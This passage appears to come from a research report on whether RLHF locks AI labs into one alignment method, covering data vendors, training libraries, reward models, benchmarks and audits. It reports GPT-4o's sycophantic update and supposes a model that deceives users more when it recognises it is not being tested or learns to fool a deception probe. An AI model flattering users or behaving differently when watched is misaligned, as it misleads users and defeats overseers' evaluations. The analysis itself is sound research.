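Tasks stop being useful when the model becomes too good at them. One interviewee said that a lab might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times and learns from the difference between successful and failed attempts, so it learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score. A task can therefore also be too hard. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%.

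As a model improves, some tasks can become too easy, and others that it always failed can become useful. The copied application that the tasks run in usually remains usable, so the lab needs only harder tasks. Labs can also use an environment as a benchmark, or record successful attempts and fine-tune a model to imitate them. One founder said that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer this kind of fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. An environment is therefore less specific to one training method than a set of preference pairs, although its grader normally scores the final result and not the steps that led to it.

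### What a lab still has after the next model

The following table applies this reasoning to everything a data budget buys. A new model generation and a new alignment method can reduce the value of different assets, and only losses from changing methods count as switching costs.

| Asset | After a new model generation | After a change of alignment method |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparisons | lose value as the model's answers change | useful for DPO, less so for methods without comparisons |
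| Prompts and expert-written answers | mostly keep their value | mostly keep their value |
| Tasks, rubrics and graders | useful until the model solves most tasks | useful wherever training scores final results |
| Environments | keep most of their value with harder tasks | useful for several kinds of training and for testing |
| Rater guidelines | need revision for new kinds of mistake | keep the standards, lose the labelling instructions |
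| Staff who manage data collection | keep their value | need some retraining |
| Relations with vendors | keep their value | keep their value if the vendor can do the new work |

A lab's skill in managing raters lasts longest. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts is not especially hard, but that managing them and catching those who let a language model do their work are harder. A lab that has learned to do this for preference comparisons could apply much of the same skill to rubrics or to judgments of reasoning steps. That skill would give it a larger advantage over a newcomer than its old data could, and the advantage would not depend on staying with RLHF.

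### Do vendors hold labs to a method?

Vendors could still create lock-in if labs depended on them and they could sell only one kind of work. What happened at Scale AI in 2025 is a good test of whether labs depend on their vendors. Customers reportedly stopped working with Scale AI in the same month that Meta bought its stake in the company and hired the founder, Alexandr Wang. Rival labs had an obvious reason to leave, because a lab's data orders reveal what it is trying to teach its models. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million by September, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that some of this growth may have come from customers leaving Scale AI.

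Mercor later lost a customer just as abruptly when Meta suspended its work with the company after a security breach in March 2026. Meta had not resumed the work by July. In both cases, labs were willing to drop a major vendor when they had a strong enough reason. But this isn't evidence that labs change methods easily, because a lab that leaves one vendor can order the same comparisons from another.

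Vendors' products are better evidence on that point. Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Turing used to supply mainly human-labelled data, and Barber and Denain report that all four now sell environments too. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a New York startup that had spent two years rebuilding hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had already invested in Deeptune (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*), so the purchase is a slightly weaker sign of demand than it looks. But it fits the rest of the market, where vendors followed labs towards automatically graded tasks.

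New suppliers can also appear quickly. Dina (2026) reports in *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* that OOAK, which sells labs real company records for training agents, passed $100 million in annualised revenue after raising only $3.7 million in early funding. If a leading lab wanted large numbers of step-by-step labels or judgments of debates, vendors would probably offer them within months. A shortage of vendors is therefore a poor explanation for why labs have neglected a method for years.

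Mercor's power over labs is also limited because model developers provide 91% of its revenue. It has more to lose from refusing a new kind of order than a lab has from placing the order elsewhere. Mercor forecasts that model developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to startups and large companies outside AI. It also plans to open an office in Asia to win customers, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

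Vendors can still influence what labs buy. They know their existing products best, and a discount on the first batch makes a familiar kind of data cheaper to try. Jai Das, whose firm Sapphire Ventures has invested in Mercor, says Mercor has built "something hard to replicate" through its years with the labs. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes one expert network, one set of evaluation methods and one training infrastructure that serve both labs and other businesses. If many customers rely on the same package, it could become a shared standard, and methods that fit it would be easier to adopt.

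The pricing of environments also puts alternatives to RLHF at a disadvantage. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A lab can save a lot by buying tasks that its competitors also use, and several labs then train on the same material with similar graders. A lab with an unusual method may have to pay the full cost of its data alone. This disadvantage comes from the size of the market rather than from money already spent on RLHF.

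### Who pays when a project ends

Most raters are contractors, and vendors assign them to projects as orders come in. Lambert compares how vendors plan their workforces to how labs schedule jobs on a computing cluster, weeks or months ahead. Raters in a field that labs want, such as programming, may move straight from one project to the next. Others may wait between projects without pay.

This arrangement makes it cheap for a lab to cancel work. If a lab changes method and cancels $3 million of preference work at Mercor, contractors lose about $2 million in pay at Mercor's usual split, and Mercor loses about $1 million, part of which would have paid its own staff. The lab keeps the $3 million, minus any cancellation fee, but loses the effort it put into instructions and calibration. Much of the cost therefore falls on people who had no say in the change. A lab with thousands of salaried raters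 would have to retrain or dismiss them, so it would have more reason to keep using a method that gave them work.

One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently brought substantially more environment building in-house, to avoid vendors' margins and keep their training priorities confidential. A permanent team is harder to pause than a six-week contract, and its managers' careers depend on the work continuing. If spending on data eventually keeps labs using a particular method, the reason is more likely to be these teams than outside raters.

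## Do reward models and training software favour some methods?

The leading labs do not publish their training software, so the best evidence about its design comes from open-source libraries. Three of the main ones are TRL (maintained by the AI company Hugging Face), OpenRLHF and verl. In their basic design, all three pass a prompt and a finished answer to a reward function, get one number back, and update the model. A developer can easily add any method that produces such a number, but debate, process supervision and internal signals each need more than that.

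### One number per answer

OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* summarises the default mode as "One prompt → one response → one reward". An earlier description of OpenRLHF put this mode at 99% of use cases. In pseudocode, the training loop looks like this:

```
repeat:
    prompts = next batch from the dataset
    answers = model.generate(prompts, 8 answers each)
    scores  = reward(prompts, answers)      # one number per answer
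    model.update(answers, scores)
```

To switch between several of the methods in use today, a developer changes one line above the loop:

```
reward = reward_model       # RLHF
reward = answer_checker     # verifiable rewards
reward = rubric_judge       # rubrics
```

Supplying a reward takes little code in practice. In TRL, the developer passes a reward model, a Python function or a list that mixes the two as a single argument, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. verl also accepts fixed rules, reward models and LLM judges. Ding explains in *Reward Loop* that the judges take the most work because the developer has to write the judge's prompt and extract a score from its reply.

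The training algorithm makes the exchange easier still. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used variant of PPO, samples several answers to each prompt and compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group contains two stories about the bear, and a reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If a checking program instead gives the first story 10 points and the second none, the mean and standard deviation are both 5. The advantages are again +1 and −1, so the developer does not have to rescale the new scores.

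### How TRL coped with earlier changes of method

TRL is more than six years old and has survived several changes of method. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) describes how reward models looked essential under PPO and became optional with DPO, before verifiable rewards brought back the scoring step in a new form. Software designed around the original reward model would have been "obsolete twice over", so TRL's developers avoid shared structure and often copy code from one method to the next. They made an exception for a general judge component, but hardly anyone used it.

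Hugging Face's *TRL* library now covers more than 75 methods and divides them into a stable part and an experimental part, whose code may change without notice. Its list of trainers puts PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, in the experimental part, and GRPO, DPO and reward-model training in the stable part. TRL also leaves the drift penalty out of GRPO by default, because several studies found that training works without it. RLHF teams had spent years tuning both PPO and that penalty, but this experience did not keep PPO in the stable part or the penalty on by default.

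Some path dependence is still possible. TRL's developers move a method to the stable part of the library when enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. A method with few users stays experimental, which gives cautious teams a reason to avoid it, much as in Arthur's model. TRL has about 3 million downloads a month, and other popular tools, such as Unsloth and Axolotl, build directly on it. Changing its stable interface has become more disruptive because it can break those tools.

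Other libraries support fewer methods. According to Hugging Face's comparison, verl, PRIME-RL and PipelineRL offer no preference methods such as DPO. Tinker, a commercial training service, supplies only basic operations, and its users write the training loop themselves. This means more work whichever method they choose, so unusual methods are at less of a disadvantage.

### What the other methods need

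The table shows what each alternative requires beyond one score per answer, and when public software began to offer it.

| Method | Extra requirement | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| Process supervision | a trained step scorer | TRL, before version 1.0, now experimental |
| Process supervision | rewards before the end of an answer | OpenRLHF's multi-turn mode, May 2025 |
| Debate | several models training together | MARTI, a modified version of OpenRLHF, May 2025 |
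| Internal signals | activations from fast text generation | vLLM, by early March 2026 |

**Process supervision** changes the last two lines of the loop:

```
steps  = split_into_steps(answers)
scores = step_scorer(prompts, steps)    # several numbers per answer
model.update(steps, scores)             # each step gets its own score
```

A developer could avoid the change by combining the step scores into one number. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the whole answer could get the lowest score, 0.2. But training would then discourage all four steps, including the three good ones, and lose the main advantage of scoring steps separately.

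Hugging Face's *PRM Trainer* documents a TRL tool that trains a step scorer from a dataset with a label for every step, but does not connect the scorer to reinforcement learning. In *Process Reward Model compatibility with PPOTrainer*, a user asks on Hugging Face's forum how to make that connection. The software also cannot compensate for poor labels. In the documentation's example, about a class of 45 pupils, a step that calculates a third of the class as 7 instead of 15 is labelled "true".

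*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) lists two more specialised libraries that offer rewards for intermediate steps or a stepwise version of GRPO. But the defaults still favour final results. verl's standard reward managers score only the last output, and an adapter in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for training in outside environments uses only the last reward in each attempt.

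**Debate** needs a different loop:

```
for each question:
    transcript = empty
    repeat 3 times:
        transcript += debater_A.generate(question, transcript)
        transcript += debater_B.generate(question, transcript)
    p = judge(question, transcript)         # chance that A is right
    debater_A.update(A's arguments, p)
    debater_B.update(B's arguments, 1 - p)
```

The opposed rewards take one extra line. Running and updating two models together is harder, because general-purpose libraries are "primarily designed for a single policy model", as *FlexMARL* (2026) puts it. (A policy is the model in training.)

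The GRPO formula can also reward the wrong performances if it pools both debaters' scores. Suppose debater A has the easier side, and over two debates the judge gives A 0.9 and 0.7, and B 0.1 and 0.3. If the software groups all four scores, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.32. A's advantages are then about +1.26 and +0.63, and B's are −1.26 and −0.63. Training would encourage A's weaker performance and discourage B's better one. If each debater has its own group, the better performance of each gets +1 and the worse one −1. *Dr. MAS* (2026) found that ordinary GRPO made training unstable for teams of models, and introduced this kind of separate normalisation for them.

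MARTI, *Dr. MAS* and similar projects give debate researchers much of the software they need, though most of this work is about cooperation. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) criticises MARTI for merely applying single-model algorithms to several models. A simpler option is to train debater A while keeping debater B fixed and treating B's arguments as feedback from the environment, which OpenRLHF's multi-turn mode already allows. The two debaters could take turns being trained.

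**Internal signals** look simplest in pseudocode:

```
answers, activations = model.generate(prompts, return_activations)
scores = reward(prompts, answers) - 0.5 * deception_probe(activations)
```

The second line fits the usual interface, but the first is harder because libraries generate answers with separate inference engines, such as vLLM, that are built for speed. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains how these engines' optimisations make activations hard to read. The engine mixes words from many users' requests in one batch, so a tool has to work out which activations belong to which answer. It also records a fixed sequence of GPU operations and replays it, which leaves no obvious place to insert a probe. Finally, it never writes attention scores, which measure how strongly each word draws on earlier ones, to the GPU's main memory, though this doesn't affect a probe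 that reads only the hidden states passed between layers.

Research tools that exposed these values were too slow for production. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, until recently, such methods were largely incompatible with models of more than 10 billion parameters running on several GPUs. Blum and colleagues then built a version of vLLM that ran ten such applications on four models with negligible slowdown and up to a hundred times less overhead than earlier tools.

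vLLM itself changed even sooner. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), from March 2026, still describes it as offering no access to internal states. On 6 March a maintainer closed an older proposal by the contributor charlotte12l because vLLM now had a more complete way to extract hidden states. The new feature reuses existing code for small "draft" models that help the main model write faster. A dummy draft model receives the hidden states and stores them, and another component saves them to a file.

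In April, *Replace worker extension with extract_hidden_states KV connector* (yubofredwang, 2026) deleted 774 lines of custom code that vLLM's feature for extracting hidden states had made unnecessary, a rare direct measure of how much less work switching now takes. vLLM's *extract hidden states* recommends the feature for training draft models, for training one model to copy another and for offline analysis, but does not mention rewards. To use it for rewards in TRL, a developer would have to write a custom generation function, an option that Hugging Face still marks as experimental. Alternatively, the developer could run each finished answer through the training copy of the model and read the activations there, which takes extra computing but avoids the inference engine.

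### Is missing software a cause or a result?

These gaps may have discouraged academics and small companies, who depend on public libraries. They could also have existed because few people wanted the missing features. The history of agent training supports the second explanation. In August 2025 *Agent Lightning* (2025) criticised TRL, OpenRLHF and verl for focusing on single exchanges and generally making developers rebuild their agents inside the training system. By March 2026 Hugging Face rated agent support in all three as flexible. The software caught up within months, while labs were buying RL environments on a large scale.

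The lack of public software is an even weaker explanation for the largest labs' choices. Blum and colleagues note that Google uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models, and that Anthropic has tested probes on real user traffic. Both labs can therefore read activations at scale. If they leave such signals out of training, the reason is probably something else, such as poor results or the risk that a model would learn to fool the probe.

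### How long does a reward model last?

A lab could reuse a good reward model for years if it worked with every new language model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a benchmark can identify such a model. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most areas, the reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. Models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the first RewardBench, which many developers had used since 2024.

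The researchers then compared benchmark scores with results in two practical uses. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They tested 113 reward models on sets of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. Benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship).

The benchmark was much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with 17 different reward models. The model started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests, and DPO on the same preference data raised its average to 60.3. PPO with reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark raised it to about the same level.

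Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they descended from a different model than the one in training. This happened even when the two models were closely related. One group of reward models started from Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the model in training came from the *Tulu 3* project, and both were built on the same Llama base model. Results also fell when a reward model had learned from prompts unlike those used in training. The experiment covers only one small starting model, but other reward-model benchmarks showed the same pattern. Best-of-N selection is probably less sensitive to these mismatches because the model that writes the answers stays fixed, while reinforcement learning keeps changing it.

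Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to "take the recipe" of a successful reward model rather than its trained weights. The recipe includes the preference data, the settings and the choice of starting model. For example, combining two public datasets gave better average scores than either one alone, whatever the starting model. A lab that follows this advice trains a new reward model from each new language model, so an existing reward model, like old preference data, makes leaving RLHF only slightly harder.

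### Do recipes and tests bind labs to reward modelling?

Benchmarks for reward models also become outdated quickly. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a project at the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) judged the first RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the strongest reward models. The best already scored above 95%, which left little room to tell them apart. The test also contained accidental clues. In some mathematics questions, the right answer appeared in a box and the wrong ones after a heading, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the format. Malik and colleagues also found signs that developers had tuned their models to the test.

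This rapid turnover makes lock-in to any one reward model unlikely, but the replacements have kept the same form. Wang and colleagues recommended another benchmark, RM-Bench, as a "drop-in replacement", and released more than 40,000 new human comparisons for training reward models. They described three earlier generations of public preference datasets, released between 2022 and 2024. Each new dataset or test makes the next reward model easier to build and compare, even after the previous one is out of date. A researcher with a new way of scoring reasoning steps benefits less from these shared datasets and tests.

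However, the shared tests do not favour only trained reward models. RewardBench 2, like the training libraries, accepts anything that can score a finished answer. LLM judges take six of the 21 places in the ranking Malik and colleagues published, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came fifth with no special training for the task.

Reward modelling may also persist because it is useful for judging qualities that are hard to check automatically, such as a story's creativity, pace and plot, as Wang and colleagues point out. Work in mathematics and programming has moved to automatic checks, and the training libraries changed to support them, which is evidence against strong lock-in.

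## Do benchmarks steer which methods get developed?

Researchers usually judge a new method by its scores on shared benchmarks, so a method whose benefits those scores don't capture may attract little further work. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a typical machine learning benchmark as having four parts: something to predict, a standard dataset split into training and test sets, a measure of success, and a public ranking. Whoever chooses these parts influences what the field counts as progress. The best evidence that such choices can redirect research comes from the history of AI before chatbots.

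### How a speech contest changed AI research

For *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) interviewed 45 people from academia, industry and government, including the officials who introduced formal testing to AI. They also searched 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for five approaches to AI, and estimated how quickly researchers were publishing on each.

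For decades DARPA, the US military's research agency, was the main funder of AI. It gave a few prominent researchers large grants with few conditions. Most of them worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write out facts and logical rules for a computer to apply. Rival schools could not agree on what would count as progress, and funding collapsed in the late 1980s after commercial systems fell short of what their makers had promised. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, had proposed a competition in speech recognition. DARPA would count how many words each system transcribed correctly from recordings its builders had never heard. The most accurate team would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

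The first contest, in 1987, had two entries. A rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University lost narrowly to a statistical one, a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical model won easily. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and the contests won acceptance for them after years of argument had failed.

Benchmarks then spread to other parts of AI. For about twenty years, several statistical methods achieved similar accuracy, and reviewers still cared about other qualities, such as how few examples a method needed. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet image recognition contest with an error rate more than 10 percentage points below any rival's. Its design was nearly the same as one from 1989, but its creators trained it on graphics processors, so they could give it 60 million adjustable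 parameters instead of 10,000. From 2013, papers on deep learning multiplied. Researchers kept publishing on the other approaches at about the same rate as before, but the field was growing fast, so those papers made up a shrinking share of the total.

Koch and Peterson explain the narrowing partly by career incentives. If researchers need a record score to publish well, their safest plan is to start from the method that holds the current record and improve it slightly. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was the "path of least resistance" because it guaranteed some improvement, while a breakthrough was unpredictable. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the study, adds that large neural networks are hard to understand, so researchers found it harder to judge them by anything except their scores.

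No one can tell from this history alone how much benchmarks mattered, because graphics processors, huge datasets and heavy spending by Google and Facebook all arrived within a few years, and neural networks could make better use of them than other methods could. Koch and Peterson include these causes in their account. Their paper counts also cannot show whether more work on the neglected approaches would have been worthwhile.

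In both 1987 and 2012, a benchmark helped an unpopular method. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and argues that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept it. Benchmarks therefore seem to help any method that raises the score, whether established or new, and to hold back methods whose advantages the score doesn't measure. For example, process supervision would do well on existing tests if it produced more correct answers, but most scores would not change if its main benefit were reasoning that people can check more easily.

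### How concentrated are the tests?

Koch had earlier measured how heavily researchers rely on the same few datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning research, to study 133 communities, each working on one broad task. This part of the study covered 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets. For each community they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Here it is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. With a correction for small samples, the formula amounts to

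G = (sum of the differences between all pairs of datasets) / ((number of datasets − 1) × total uses)

Suppose a community has four datasets and uses one of them seven times and the others once each. Three of the six possible pairs differ by 6 and the other three do not differ, so the differences add up to 18. With 10 uses in total, G is 18 / (3 × 10), or 0.60. The median G for real communities in 2020 was also 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each community, Koch and colleagues estimated that G had risen by 0.113 since 2015. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

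The trend was weaker in language research, the field closest to today's alignment work, and even its direction there depended somewhat on the statistical model. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch said that the study measured the risk of distorted research and did not test whether any distortion had occurred. He suggested that it might occur when a researcher knows of a more suitable dataset but uses a famous one so that others will take the paper seriously.

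AI labs now choose their tests much more freely. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. Company announcements and academic papers are not directly comparable, but a lab with this much choice can probably find a benchmark on which its preferred method looks good.

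The most popular benchmarks still test similar skills. Ten of the top fifteen include mathematics, and another three test programming. A program can check the answers to many of these tasks, so a lab that uses verifiable rewards is training its model on tasks very similar to those whose results it will later advertise. None of the 231 benchmarks measured safety or bias. Baack and colleagues excluded model cards, the technical documents where labs usually report such results, so the finding shows where labs compete publicly and not everything they measure. An alignment method that made a model safer without improving its mathematics would not have improved these headline results.

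### How the choice of tasks changes the winner

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, tested how much a ranking depends on which tasks are used. The title echoes Hooker's hardware lottery, but here a method needs to suit the accepted tests rather than the available chips. They took the scores of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and recalculated the average for different selections of tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first, and the top three appeared in almost 60 different orders.

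Most of the 55 models were variants of the Transformer, the standard design for language models. When models are nearly equal, a small change in the tasks can reorder them, so switching between six winners does not necessarily mean that a benchmark steers research towards a worse method. Dehghani and colleagues make a more substantial argument about the GLUE benchmark. Seven of its eight tasks require a model to compare two or more pieces of text, which suits Transformers because they can relate words in one piece directly to words in another. Different but equally reasonable tasks might have encouraged other designs. This argument is plausible, but they did not test it with an experiment.

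The same arithmetic would apply to alignment methods. Suppose a model trained on preferences scores 70 for users' votes and 60 for correct answers, while one trained with process supervision scores 60 and 62. The first has the higher average, 65 to 61. A third test might measure how often reviewers can find a model's mistakes by reading its reasoning. If the two models scored 40 and 60 on that test, the second would have the higher average, about 61 to 57, although neither model had changed.

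Dehghani and colleagues expect a completely new approach to do poorly at first on an established benchmark, because other researchers have already tuned their methods for it, often by reusing one another's code and settings.

None of these historical studies tracked an alignment method. They mostly concern model designs and published academic work, while labs choose alignment methods partly on the basis of private tests. Most benchmarks also score a finished model regardless of how developers trained it. A benchmark is most likely to favour one alignment method when it closely resembles that method's training signal, as the best-known public chatbot ranking does.

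### Does Arena favour preference training?

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Labs collect preference data for RLHF in the same way, apart from the anonymity and the public voters.

Arena also uses the same scoring formula as reward models, Bradley-Terry. A 1-point lead from a reward model means a 73% chance of winning, which corresponds to a lead of about 174 points on Arena's scale. If a lab's reward model predicted Arena's voters perfectly, training that raised the reward of every answer by 1 would raise the language model's Arena rating by about 174 points. Scores on reasoning steps and readings from probes have no such direct connection to Arena ratings. Methods that use them help on Arena only if they also produce answers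 that visitors prefer.

Labs have had good reasons to care about their Arena ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) describe Arena as the standard way to compare chatbots and say it strongly influences the press and industry. They examined data from January 2024 to April 2025, covering about 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, and found that a few developers had large advantages.

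Arena let selected developers privately test several variants of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested as many as 27 in one month before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best result would inflate a rating even if the variants were equally good. If each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 would be about 20 points too high on average. When the variants differ, the developer can pick the one that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the most accurate or the most honest.

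OpenAI and Google also had the advantage of more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

This is strong evidence that a lab can train a model specifically to do well on Arena. It does not show that preference training benefits more than other methods, because the experiment changed the data and did not compare alignment methods. The researchers also had a stake in the result, since several worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and believed that Arena showed them to visitors too rarely. The company behind Arena denied helping labs game the ranking, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months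 after launching its product*. Wikiwand's *Arena (AI platform)* records that the company changed its policies after criticism.

Arena has since become a business that sells evaluations to labs. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. The company says OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to refine their models for real products and users' preferences (Pulse 2.0, *LMArena*). Labs are therefore paying for the votes to guide development as well as for publicity, which gives Arena more influence over how they train their models.

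In October 2026 Arena also added an alignment ranking that checks whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). A visitor who picks the more pleasing answer could easily miss all three faults. If labs come to care about this ranking as much as the original one, Arena's bias towards preference training should weaken.

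### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A lab that trains a model on users' approval and then tests for that approval can end up releasing a model that flatters users and endorses bad ideas. This happened at OpenAI, which updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the new version three days later.

OpenAI explained in early May that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want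 to hear, and it trusted the favourable numbers.

The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem. If people approve of both useful and flattering answers, training on approval can increase flattery, and the extra flattery will then look like an improvement in a test that measures approval. The expert testers noticed something wrong because they did more than report which answers they enjoyed.

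OpenAI did give its numbers more weight than its testers' doubts in this case, but the numbers came from the company's own trials, not a public benchmark. The mistake also lasted only days. OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even without numbers to support them. It corrected its rewards and tests but kept the general method, which a lab would do whether it was locked into RLHF or considered RLHF basically sound.

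### How quickly labs abandon a benchmark

OpenAI was not slow to give up SWE-bench Verified, even though it had built the test itself, which suggests that labs are not strongly attached to their benchmarks. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, gives a model a real software bug to fix and then runs hidden tests on the result. In 2024, three experienced engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems for OpenAI, which kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became a standard figure in announcements of new models.

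OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. Some tests, for instance, required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. The leading models that OpenAI examined, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could also reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory, so a higher score might only mean that a model had seen more of the test during training.

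OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which other developers had even less time to get used to. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

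If the 30% of tasks that were broken had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, and in others a model may have guessed an unstated requirement. Faulty tests therefore raised the score in some cases and lowered it in others, and a lab that used it to compare two training methods could have chosen the one whose model was better at passing faulty tests.

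Other developers have been slower to respond to criticism. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it reviewed in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the year's mentions of the test in model announcements came after that report. The criticism clearly deterred few developers, though the figure does not show that they ignored it, because the test was only months old and becoming more popular anyway.

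SWE-bench and its successor measure ability, so OpenAI's decisions are only indirect evidence about alignment methods. They show that a lab may stop using a benchmark even after money has been spent on it, but not that labs are equally ready to change what kind of thing they measure. Both versions run automatic tests on finished code, which is also how verifiable rewards work. OpenAI replaced one benchmark with another of the same kind, much as developers of reward models did with their own benchmarks. In its February post, OpenAI also pointed to GDPval, in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the whole result, but described this approach as resource-intensive.

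### Do behavioural audits treat all methods alike?

Behavioural audits test models for bad conduct rather than ability. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automates much of this work. A researcher describes a situation, such as an office assistant that discovers evidence of fraud in its employer's files. One AI model, the auditor, plays the people involved and simulates the software tools, while the model under test responds. Another model reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery and other faults. In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 situations on 14 models from several developers.

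An audit like this doesn't require knowing how the model was trained. If debate or process supervision made a model more honest in these conversations, its score would improve, just as it would with RLHF. In this respect, audits are fairer to unfamiliar methods than Arena is. They can also detect problems that users' votes may encourage, such as sycophancy.

They still have two possible biases. The first comes from the judge, an LLM that scores transcripts against written descriptions of good and bad conduct, very much like the judge in RLAIF. A lab that trains with a similar judge and similar principles will tend to do well on the audit, including in cases where both judges make the same mistake. The resemblance is looser than the one between RLHF and Arena, because the audit covers long conversations with tools and the lab may not know which situations it will include.

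The second bias concerns conduct that never appears in a transcript. Suppose two models each deceive the simulated user in 1% of audits. The first would do the same in real use, but the second would deceive real users 5% of the time, because it behaves better when it recognises a test. Both get the same audit score. A method that reduced the gap between behaviour in audits and in real use, perhaps by training on signals from a model's activations, would have a real benefit that the audit could not measure. Arena's managers raised a similar worry about ordinary benchmarks when they announced their latest funding. IT之家 reported their argument that a fixed test stops working once a model realises it is being tested.

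Auditors can reduce this bias by using more realistic situations, or by examining a model's activations as well as its words. Until they do so routinely, methods that shape visible behaviour have an advantage. The bias is a fairly small obstacle to process supervision, whose effects on written reasoning an auditor can read, and a larger one to methods that aim mainly at hidden motives. Debate faces a different difficulty, because its main purpose is to help a weaker judge reach the right answer, and an audit of a single model's conduct does not measure that.

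### Do safety frameworks and laws fix the tests?

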